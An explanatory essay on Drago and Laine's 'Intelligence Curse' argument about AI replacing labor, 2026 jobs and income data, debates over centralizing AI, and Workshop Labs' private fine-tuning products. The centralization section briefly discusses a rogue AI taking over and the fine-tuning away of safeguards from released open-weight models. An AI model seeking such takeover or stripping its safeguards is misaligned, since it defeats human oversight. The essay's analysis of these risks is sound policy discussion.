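# Workshop Labs and "The Intelligence Curse": from an argument about AI and human labor to a company

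## What is the intelligence curse, and is there evidence for it?

The intelligence curse is the claim that once AI does most paid work, governments and companies will stop investing in ordinary people because the investment will no longer pay. The name comes from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays published online that April. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Drago had studied history and politics at Oxford, managed winning local election campaigns in North Carolina, and led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Laine came from AI safety research and had written *A History of the Future*, a scenario of the years to 2040, according to MATS's *Rudolf Laine* profile. By September 2025, when Drago gave the interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence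 Curse* (2025), he and Laine had founded Workshop Labs to build AI that each user trains and controls. The company joined the AI lab Thinking Machines in April 2026, and both founders now work there.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The essays use OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data.

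### The argument

Drago and Laine use the term "powerful actors" for states, corporations and bureaucracies that command large resources. They argue that these actors look after ordinary people for two self-interested reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who keeps power, because they can vote a government out or credibly threaten to overthrow it.

At present this works out well for most people in rich countries. A state with a mixed economy can only tax what its citizens produce, so it gains from making them productive. Schools, roads, honest courts and a safety net for people who take risks all do that, and they also make life better. Companies have similar incentives. Silicon Valley firms offered stock options, free meals and a laundry service because they needed programmers, and programmers could leave. People who are useful in this way can bargain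 for things that cost the state or their employer money.

The essays then describe how AI could undo the arrangement:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the tasks that employers pay people for, and does them better, faster or more cheaply. The essays call this labor-replacing AI.
2. Money then buys results directly. An employer who wants a brilliant researcher today has to find one, judge the talent and persuade the person to come. With labor-replacing AI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy.
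3. Revenue moves. Companies earn from their AI systems, and states live on taxes from those companies and from whoever owns the land, energy and data centers.
4. Spending on people stops earning a return. Schools, wages and welfare become pure costs, and a state that keeps paying them risks falling behind a rival that puts the money into AI.
5. The threat that people pose to their rulers shrinks as well. Better surveillance can find an uprising early, and autonomous weapons can put it down without soldiers who might refuse.

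If step 1 happens in full, steps 2 and 3 are fairly ordinary economics. Step 4 also requires assuming that powerful actors mostly follow their incentives. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but think incentives matter more in the long run, and they borrow a historical case from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons armed a small chariot-riding elite, which then dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantry armies, so power spread out and economic inequality fell. States adopted these arrangements because they had to match whatever won wars, not because they judged them better.

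People would lose social mobility as well as income. If capital can directly buy superhuman work in any field, a person who starts with nothing has no way to reach the top, and whoever held capital when labor-replacing AI arrived keeps the advantage permanently. Even the best case in the essays is a society like Norway, but richer and more unequal, in which nobody's position changes much.

### The comparison with oil states

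Some governments already do not depend on their people's work. They are funded by a resource, usually oil, and taxes on citizens matter little. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Many suffer from the resource curse, the tendency of some resource-rich countries to have poorer citizens and worse government than more diversified ones. A government funded by mining needs roads to the port but has little financial reason to build good schools. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

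The more instructive cases come from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's paper *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), which Drago and Laine quote at length. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and the same autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman public services grew fast, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. (Child mortality normally includes infant deaths, so a like-for-like comparison would hardly flatter Equatorial Guinea.)

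The same income per head led to opposite results, which suggests that a government's revenue alone doesn't determine how its people fare. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. All else equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to form narrow, self-enriching coalitions, but they find that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off the population with welfare instead. Most of the Gulf monarchies fit this pattern, especially Oman. On this account, the financial incentive to look after people matters, but the threat of revolt can be enough without it.

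Norway is the happier exception. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue there, and the sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable bureaucracy. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

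Some scholars doubt that there is a general resource curse. In a 2011 reappraisal, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods instead of comparing them at one moment, and found that oil and mineral wealth did not make them more authoritarian. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a badly governed country develops few other industries. Oil then makes up a large share of its economy and can appear to have caused the bad government. If the critics are right, the analogy is much weaker evidence for the intelligence curse, though the incentive argument does not strictly need it. Even if the resource curse is real but harms only countries with weak institutions, not all the countries that now lead in AI resemble Equatorial Guinea, since the United States was a rich democracy before the AI windfall.

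Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil, for several reasons. An oil state still needs people to staff its army, ministries and wells, but AI combined with robotics could replace them. Oil runs out or loses its market, so a farsighted ruler has reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, while AI keeps improving. Oman's route would no longer be available if revolt stopped being a credible threat. They add that few countries are governed like Norway and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the 19th year in a row.

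The point about staffing seems the strongest. The other 70% of Norway's revenue came from outside oil, much of it from people's work, and Norwegians ran the state that managed the money. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but weak evidence about a democracy that hardly needs its citizens' labor, and the essays include no example of such a country.

### Three objections, and whether votes are enough

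Drago and Laine reject the common reply that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference doesn't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school. They say the same of any service that people used to pay for out of wages they no longer earn. This shows that preferences alone don't protect jobs. But they also assume that parents cannot make the state pay, which is a claim about politics rather than labor markets.

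A second objection is that an economy needs consumers, so companies can't let everyone become poor. The essays' reply to this one is stronger. Production needs buyers, but there can be few of them. States want territory and security, rich individuals may want to colonize Mars, and firms can trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves. Companies that sell to the general public would shrink along with their customers' incomes. However, those companies are large and well connected today, and would presumably lobby hard to keep their customers solvent while they still had the influence.

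The most important objection is that people who lose their wages can still vote, and so can vote for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Drago and Laine offer four replies.

- Governments are already short of money, and the explosive growth that could fund a generous payment may arrive only with general-purpose robots, some time after office jobs have gone.
- A country that taxes its AI companies heavily may lose ground to one that does not.
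- Large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. (They take this from the book *The Great Leveler*.)
- A basic income would be hard to extend to people in countries that have no AI industry to tax.

The last of these is hard to answer, because a voter in Kenya has no say over taxes in California. The others are weaker than they look. The history of inequality is about narrowing the gap between rich and poor, but a basic income would only have to keep people comfortable, which takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Rich democracies also already support a large number of pensioners, who do little paid work and receive a great deal of public money, in part because they vote.

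The pensioner case has limits, though. Retired people earned their claims by working, workers hope to retire too, and current workers' taxes pay for much of the cost. A whole population living on transfers from a few companies would have none of these protections. People could not strike or withhold taxes they no longer paid, and the army would not need them as soldiers. They would have only their votes to protect them, election after election, against the people who controlled nearly all the revenue.

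So in a country with strong institutions, votes could probably preserve powerful actors' incentive to care about people for a good while. The essays go too far for such countries when they state flatly that powerful actors would have no incentive to care, and Drago and Laine themselves give votes as one of the two reasons for caring. Votes are much less likely to preserve that incentive indefinitely with nothing else behind them, and autocracies have no meaningful votes to begin with. Drago and Laine call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse, and their three-part response is to avert AI catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy. A similar worry about relying on transfers has reached mainstream policy. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, has argued for putting full employment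 ahead of cash payments because tight job markets give workers options.

### Pyramid replacement, and the jobs figures for 2026

All of this depends on AI replacing workers, and in the essays Drago and Laine forecast how that would happen. A large office-based firm is shaped like a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom and a few executives at the top, and it has to hire new juniors every year as people rise or leave. Drago and Laine predict that AI will replace these workers from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. When AI first becomes able to do junior work, they expect most firms to hire fewer graduates but not fire anyone, since the tools will still have glitches and layoffs look bad. As the systems improve, firms will stop entry-level hiring altogether. They will then use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to lay off juniors, and later managers, until only the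 top executives are left and perhaps, in a few firms, not even those. Regulation, unions or cautious managers could slow the process, and it would affect some functions, such as software, before others.

"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that the damage to employment will show up first in the hiring of young people for office jobs, rather than in layoffs.

The 2026 figures mostly match. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, put American white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, roughly 1.5 million (4.5%) below its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. Irwin and Brown quote the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In the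 year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

Other sources offer similar evidence. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the job market for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, has become as hard as in a major recession. Workers without degrees, meanwhile, may have their best market in years, according to a Burning Glass analysis discussed in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026). At large public technology firms, employees aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% of staff in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025, according to data on more than 120,000 people published by ABC 17 News.

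In two and a half years, about half of any group aged 21 to 25 turns 26. A firm that stopped hiring young people entirely in early 2023, for whatever reason, would therefore see roughly that last drop through aging alone. The numbers are good evidence of a near-freeze in junior hiring, but little evidence of its cause.

The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers name two other possible causes: higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring surge. These better explain the start of the slump, because white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few firms could have handed real work to AI. The job-posting figures also use an average that includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, which makes any later year look weak. But if firms were only correcting for overhiring, white-collar employment should have returned to its earlier trend, and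 it is well below that. The trend is extrapolated from 2005–2019, though, and growth might have slowed anyway because the population is aging. A reasonable reading is that interest rates and overhiring began the slump and that AI has become part of the reason it has not ended, though these figures don't show how large a part.

### Labor's share of income

If AI lets money replace workers, a growing share of national income should go to owners. The share going to workers has reached record lows. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing the country's output) in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*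 that labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter on a different measure, also the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began tracking it in 1947.

Most of that decline came before generative AI was on the market. The Bureau's figure was 63.9% in early 2000. Since 2010 it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). So workers had already lost between seven and ten of the eleven points they have lost since 2000, which leaves between one and four that AI could have added. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Economists usually blame the fall on some mix of foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms.

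Even that remainder may not come from replacing workers. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against $74.4 billion in the first. If chipmakers and data-center owners are earning a lot from the AI construction boom, labor's share falls without anyone losing a job to a machine. Productivity is a partial check, because firms that replaced staff with software on a large scale should be producing far more per hour of human work. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War. Replacing labor across the whole economy would probably raise productivity faster, but a slump confined to junior office jobs could easily be too small to show up in this figure.

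### The tax indicator

By Drago and Laine's own test, the curse is taking hold when the budgets of ordinary countries start to look like those of resource-rich states. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining brings in about a third in Congo. In the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022.

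Judging by the 2022 figure, the intelligence curse had not started. The corporate share was 11.5% and would have to nearly triple to match even Norway's dependence on oil. But ChatGPT came out that year, so the figure is useful as a baseline and doesn't reflect any effects AI has had since.

The indicator also has problems that newer data would not fix. A bakery with forty employees pays corporate tax too, so a rising corporate share does not necessarily mean that the state has stopped depending on human work. Governments set the tax rates, so a corporate tax cut could hold the share down even while wages collapsed. The indicator would also flag Norway, which treats its people about as well as any country does. At best, the corporate share measures how exposed a country is to the curse. Detecting the curse itself would require tracking whether revenue from income and payroll taxes falls,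 and whether spending on schools and welfare then falls too.

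## What did the authors propose, and why did they put diffusion at the center?

Drago and Laine's response has three parts, listed in the order the world would need them: avert, diffuse, democratize. They worked backwards from the society they want, and the argument in The Intelligence Curse is easier to follow that way.

1. Democratic institutions could share AI's benefits with everyone. But they are unlikely to hold if the people who run them gain by neglecting the public, and the damage may start while reformers are still at work.
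2. People therefore need to keep their economic relevance, meaning the ability to produce something others will pay for and the bargaining power this gives. That requires diffusion: spreading AI capability, and control over it, to many people and small organizations.
3. Diffusion also puts dangerous capability in more hands. Some of those people may cause a catastrophe, and the fear of one gives governments a reason to lock AI down, which would end diffusion. So the world has to harden itself first.

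Diffusion is at the center of the proposal because it is the only part that acts directly on the incentives of powerful actors. Good laws can restrain such actors when they no longer need people, but if diffusion works, they will still need people.

Drago and Laine think technology shapes the incentives of powerful actors, so they want to build AI that keeps people useful to those actors. They call this approach differential technological development and credit Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with advocating it. The idea is that people can choose which of the possible technologies to build. Drago and Laine also considered relying on AI to help whole societies coordinate better and avoid destructive competition. They would welcome that, but expect AI to replace labor first.

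### Democratize

Some of the democratic proposals are tools. An AI advocate could tell policymakers what a population thinks in far more detail than a poll can. Other systems could identify which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they wanted. These tools would help most where a government already wants to serve its voters, because knowing what people want doesn't give a government a reason to provide it.

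The legal proposals have more force. Drago and Laine want governments to speed up courts and legislatures, because a president with AI staff could otherwise act before either could respond. They also want states to prepare for a time when many people produce nothing of market value. A public fund could own stakes in highly automated companies and pay a fixed percentage to citizens, or a constitution could require the government to meet basic needs.

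They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. They admit this sounds silly now, but they want the rule in place before companies try to give AI those roles. The ban would keep humans at the top of every company, but one person could still own a thousand companies run by AI, so the public fund would do more to spread power.

### Diffuse, in two stages

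In the first stage, people still do useful work, and Drago and Laine want to make that stage last. They want developers to favor AI that complements human labor, by making workers more productive, over AI that replaces it. Doing a whole job means setting goals, keeping track of the situation, making plans and carrying them out, but a person can choose the goal and handle the exceptions while software does most of the rest. Their example in 2025 was Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge and was, they wrote, the fastest-growing AI startup.

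The tools they ask for include easy fine-tuning, so that a small firm can build its own local knowledge into a model, and ways for people to own their data and keep it from the big AI companies. They also want cheap models, especially open-weight ones, because an employer could afford to replace a skilled employee with a system that costs $20,000 a year, but the employee may not be able to afford that system and compete.

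A longer first stage would help in two ways. First, politics is slow, and a country that notices full automation and goes through it within one election cycle will probably react badly. Second, the longer many people earn money with AI, the more of them acquire capital, skills and a share of the AI economy before their labor loses its value.

Drago and Laine concede that these tools might mostly reward the very talented. They answer that even if only a small fraction of people stayed economically relevant, states and companies would still invest in people to cultivate rare talent. But the search for talent gives a government a reason to fund schools, not to look after a fifty-year-old it has already passed over. Drago and Laine accept that redistribution would matter more in such an economy.

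In the second stage, AI does almost everything better than people, who mostly own, delegate and set goals. For this stage the authors propose user alignment, which means training a model to follow one person's values and judgment instead of a company's general policy. Each person would have their own agents, which would earn money by drawing on that person's taste and tacit knowledge, or know-how they have not written down. The income would belong to the person, and the state would tax that income instead of the agents' activities. Because the state would depend on taxes from millions of people, it would have a reason to care how they were doing.

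All of this depends on the owner's judgment continuing to add something that others will pay for, and nobody knows how long it will. If that judgment added nothing, the agent would earn just as much without its owner, who would receive the income only because of laws that a government could change. Drago and Laine say that strong democratic institutions become more important at this point. That seems right, but it means that diffusion, which has to support democracy in the first stage, depends on democracy to protect people's property in the second.

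The plan could still work if the first stage spread ownership so widely that owners could defend it politically, as homeowners can. A house would be worth as much with someone else living in it, but governments rarely try to confiscate homes in countries where most voters own one.

### Avert

Drago and Laine propose mostly practical measures for averting catastrophe. Laboratories can order DNA by post, and when the essays came out, suppliers screened orders voluntarily and mainly for known pathogens. Drago and Laine would require suppliers to check who their customers are, and would add AI that estimates whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. In cybersecurity, they worry most about old code that runs physical infrastructure at organizations with little technical skill. They support the Great Refactor, a plan to have AI rewrite existing code from the ground up to make it more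 secure. They also want more research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their creators give them, and on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from systems that don't.

They expect each measure to miss some threats, so they would layer many of them. To build the technology fast, they ask for government-supported crash programs modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. They would also ban gain-of-function research, in which labs create pathogens with pandemic potential. So they are willing to have governments forbid dangerous things, but they object to putting a few people in control of AI.

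There may be little time for this part of the plan, which includes work such as rewriting the software of water treatment plants. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### Should AI be centralized or spread?

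The case against centralizing is largely historical. Marxist-Leninists promised that their dictatorship would be temporary, but it gave Stalin his powers. Drago and Laine also cite Robert Higgs' book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which argues that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. An authority that controlled labor-replacing AI would also control most of the economy, and nobody could hold it to its promises. Drago and Laine thought centralizing policies were politically infeasible in 2025, but they expected that to change after a large AI-enabled attack or a rogue AI's attempt to cause mass deaths. This is a large part of why they want to harden the world against such threats early.

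They name several proposals that they think lead this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed locking down the AI labs and launching a national effort called "The Project". The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty among all UN member states and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. The agency would approve deployments and any new training runs above a certain size, for example 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is fewer than GPT-2 had in 2019.

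According to Drago and Laine, PauseAI concedes that centralizing AI might make a takeover more likely but offers no remedy. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* gives this warning about plans to put all AI development in a single organization, and adds that "this is not a PauseAI proposal". PauseAI may have reworded the page after the essays came out. The group says it would halt only the largest general models, and only until provably safe AI becomes possible.

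The Project would build AGI and put it in the government's hands, so the worry about economic control fully applies to it. An agency that only refuses permission, by contrast, has no AI workforce of its own. While its refusals held, labor-replacing AI would not arrive and people would stay economically relevant without any new tools, so a pause could serve the purpose of the first stage of diffusion quite well. The worry returns when the pause ends, because whoever decided who could resume, and when, would have enormous power. A threshold of 1 billion parameters would also cover many models small enough to run on a laptop, which are the ones individuals can most easily control.

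Scher (2025) argued for going further in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, on the grounds that superintelligence could end humanity and the world needs time to learn how to build AI safely. Scher proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research, as arms control treaties restrict weapons. Scher accepted that checking compliance would be hard, particularly telling benign AI from dangerous AI.

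People who take these dangers seriously have another reason to oppose releasing powerful open-weight models. A company can limit what people do with a model on its own servers. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and fine-tune the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies. If the model later turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the defenses must already be ready.

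In a footnote, Drago and Laine reply to the argument that centralizing AI makes a rogue takeover less likely. They say a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which everyone else has capable AI too, as long as AI doesn't improve itself extremely fast. If a rogue system could quickly become far more powerful than the rest, widely distributed but weaker AI would be little defense, and they agree that the priority would then be to prevent such a system from existing.

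Drago and Laine thought the condition would probably hold. In their forecast, robotics slows explosive growth, and AI improves fastest where it has a huge dataset or short digital tasks that reward success. A reader on the online forum LessWrong told them that many major labs already treat self-improvement as the default path. The reader therefore found it hard to worry about jobs when people might first lose control of AI altogether.

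News from 2026 makes the condition look less safe. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because mathematics suits AI unusually well, since computers can check many of the answers. But much of AI research is also code that a computer can run and score.

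Even if self-improvement is slow, the footnote's argument is more convincing about rogue AI than about terrorism. Many well-equipped defenders could notice and resist an AI that was gathering resources, but an engineered virus can spread no matter how good everybody's AI is. The plan relies on finishing the hardening before such an attack.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

A partial test came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This newer cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses.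 Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the two companies and six others, including Apple and Google, had urged all organizations to switch as soon as possible.

Drago and Laine describe locking AI down and building defenses as two separate paths, but the companies did some of both. Secrecy gives people time to switch, after which the secret loses most of its value. It keeps some because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later. When a finding threatened nobody, Anthropic published it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, and reports that neither affected any system in use.

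The government's role is closer to what Drago and Laine feared. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, asked the labs to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them complied. The NSA is also considering security clearances for the researchers and a first look at any significant finding. VandeHei adds that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He thinks this is smart policy. The pressure to centralize came without a disaster, which is less provocation than Drago and Laine expected.

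But code-breaking is an unusual subject. The US government tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s and failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be formal requirements. Even strict control of one line of research would be much less than a government takeover of AI.

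Several experts doubt that secrecy can last. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the work that Americans could not. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. (Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

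Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, a source told Reuters in the story that Geo News republished, and Anthropic's pause began in October. If those estimates are right, a Chinese lab could be able to find the same weaknesses by about January 2027, perhaps months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching, and most organizations will probably take longer. Secrecy can help for a short while, but the protection has to come from the switch, as Drago and Laine would predict.

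Cryptography was also an easy case for hardening. Ma (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that governments and businesses had been preparing for years to replace existing cryptography because of quantum computers. The replacement therefore already existed when AI found the flaws, but nobody has a replacement ready for the human immune system. The episode is even weaker evidence for open-weight release, because the models that found the flaws were still unreleased, and defenders would have had no head start if anyone could have downloaded them.

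## What did Workshop Labs build, and how did it follow from the essays?

Workshop Labs built Garden, a personal AI; Trellis, a system for training very large models; and Silo, a private version of the whole process in which even the company could not read a user's data. The products came out of an argument about knowledge that people have and AI labs lack.

### The argument about knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can run an economy well, because the facts it needs are scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. A corporation can miss the demand for a coffee shop on one street, while somebody who lives there keeps hearing about it from the neighbors. An AI planner would have the same problem. To collect all these facts, it would need a camera on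 every corner and a spy in every cafe, and people have usually resisted that kind of surveillance.

Tacit knowledge is also scarce on the internet, where language models get most of their training data. Drago and Laine think this is why the models drift toward "a bland average of what's online", and they call tacit knowledge "the bedrock for maintaining human relevance".

Drago turned this into a case for a company in the Future of Life Institute interview, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* republished with a transcript. It has four steps:

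1. Tacit knowledge and local information are what AI labs find hardest to obtain. Drago thinks long-term AI progress depends on them, and that the labs are after them when they build AI into browsers or hire experts to help design training tasks.
2. A model trained on one person's knowledge makes that person much more productive.
3. If the AI provider can see the data, it can train a replacement for the person, or sell the data to the person's boss.
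4. So the person has to control both the data and the model.

Drago says that in 2015, most people other than dissidents got only worse ads for caring about privacy. Now, he says, people who give their data away could lose their livelihoods, which makes data "kind of the new social security number".

The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that a mathematics student on a low salary might be offered hundreds of dollars per proof to help train a model, and would probably take the money. Drago replied that the labs won't pay everyone on earth a few hundred dollars, and that a private tool has to be better than the generic one anyway, because few people choose a worse product for its privacy. The second point seems right, but a lab wouldn't need to pay everyone. If a few hundred good accountants sold detailed records of how they work, a model trained on those records could do much of what other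 accountants do, including those who had kept their data private.

Local information is harder to buy up like this. Only a few people know what a particular client wants this month, and that knowledge soon goes out of date. The company's first step is therefore much more convincing for knowledge of particular people and places than for skills that a whole profession shares.

For the second step, Drago gives the example of the artist known as Nomads and Vagabonds, who illustrated the essays. As Drago understands it, the artist fine-tunes an image model on their own work, generates hundreds of pictures and releases very few. Drago says he can't get anything like those results himself. The example supports the claim that training a model on a person's own work helps, though a good part of the skill is in choosing which pictures to release, which the artist still does by eye.

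### A hypothetical example

In an invented example, a self-employed estimator prices repairs to old houses. Her files contain 3,000 past quotes and the final cost of each job, so they show which streets have bad drains and which builders run late. She charges $500 a quote and writes four a week. With a model trained on her files to write the first drafts, she could complete ten a week, raising her weekly income from $2,000 to $5,000 if there is enough demand.

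If the provider can see her files, it can pool them with other estimators' files and sell quotes directly to homeowners for $50. She gains until that service launches, after which the provider and the homeowners gain at her expense. If the provider can't see the files, it earns a subscription fee and she keeps the rest of the gain.

A competitor could still get the estimator's knowledge some other way. Her old clients all have copies of their quotes, and other estimators may be willing to sell theirs. It also helps that she is self-employed, because an employee's files usually belong to the employer, who could train a model on them without asking. In response to the conflict between workers and management, Drago says that about half of Americans work at small and medium-sized businesses, where most people do something the business would miss. He hopes personal models will let these businesses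 match the efficiency of large ones, and that many more will start.

### What the company took from the essays, and what it left

Four items on the essays' list of technologies correspond closely to something the company made.

| What the essays asked for | What Workshop Labs built |
|---|---|
| Easy fine-tuning, so that people and small firms can put their own knowledge and taste into a model | Trellis |
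| Control over one's own local data | Silo, which locked the company out of the data and the finished model |
| Confidential computing: processing data on hardware whose operator can't look inside | Silo's trusted execution environments |
| User alignment | Garden, as an attempt to train a model on one person's taste |

Workshop Labs took on only some of the proposals that The Intelligence Curse makes under diffusion. It did not take on better interfaces, augmented reality tools or non-surgical brain-computer interfaces, all meant to let people direct AI faster. It also relied on other developers for the open-weight models it fine-tuned. Drago calls cheap, widely available AI a precondition for breaking the curse, because a monopolist could keep raising the price of the model underlying everyone's personal version.

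Workshop Labs left nearly all of the "avert" part to governments and other companies. The Intelligence Curse says biosecurity is the hardest area for the private sector to handle alone. Besides the rules for DNA suppliers, it asks governments to fund wastewater testing for fast-spreading pathogens. It also lists ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems and a germ-killing haze for hospitals and ports. The company also left the work on democratic institutions to others.

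### Garden

Garden was Workshop Labs' product for individuals. Its web page in late 2025, *AI that makes you irreplaceable*, describes three stages called Plant, Grow and Use. A user adds their data, and the model learns their voice, style and areas of knowledge. It then brings up things they should be thinking about, including connections they may have forgotten. New emails, documents and calendar events keep the model up to date.

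Some of this doesn't require training a model. To remind somebody of a forgotten promise, a search tool can find the old email and pass it to a generic chatbot, which is cheaper than training. Training ought to matter more for taste, because there is usually no single document describing a person's taste that a search could find. The company's claim that it could "Train AIs to Have Your Taste" was therefore the one on the page that most needed evidence, but the page includes no measurements.

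### Trellis and the 50-fold claim

Trellis was the training code. The team wanted to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the existing free tools worked poorly for models that large.

Kimi is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The team's first method split the parameters among all the chips and gathered each layer whenever a calculation needed it. With Kimi, this meant moving many experts to use only a few. The team then added expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its own chip and sends the tokens there, and made other improvements.

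Together these changes raised the speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to a March 2026 post on the forum Hacker News by addiefoote8, a member of the team. At that speed, 10 million tokens of training data would take 25 minutes instead of about 22 hours.

The company advertised a 50-fold speed advantage, which probably comes from these two figures, since 6,660 is 53 times 125. If so, the baseline was an early version of the team's own code, using a method the team considered a bad fit for the model. The speedup is real engineering progress, but it doesn't mean that Trellis was 50 times faster than the best alternative a customer could buy. A customer would care more about price. addiefoote8 wrote, without giving prices, that Trellis cost less per token than anything else on the market, including Thinking Machines' training service,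 Tinker.

The company planned to publish the code within a week or two, once it had checked whether faster training on fairly small setups would help people make biological weapons. Drago expected that it would not. The concern about diffusion in the essays applies here, because code that makes it cheap to train a large model on an estimator's quotes does the same for virology papers.

### Silo: following one user's data

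The simplest way to keep a personal model private is to run it at home, but a trillion-parameter model needs a server. Silo was meant to let people use a server without its owner seeing anything.

It relied on trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a computer. The processor keeps their contents encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read them. Workshop Labs ran the enclaves with Tinfoil, a startup that describes the system in its launch post for Tinfoil Containers (Tinfoil, 2026). According to the post, the big cloud companies offered protected graphics chips only one at a time, far too few for a model like Kimi. Tinfoil offered up to eight together.

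One user's data would go through Silo like this:

1. The user's device asks the server to prove what software it is running, and refuses to connect if the proof fails.
2. The device encrypts the user's emails and documents and sends them. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. Inside the enclave, the software fine-tunes an open-weight model on the data.
4. The user's key locks the finished model, whose weights never leave the enclave in readable form.
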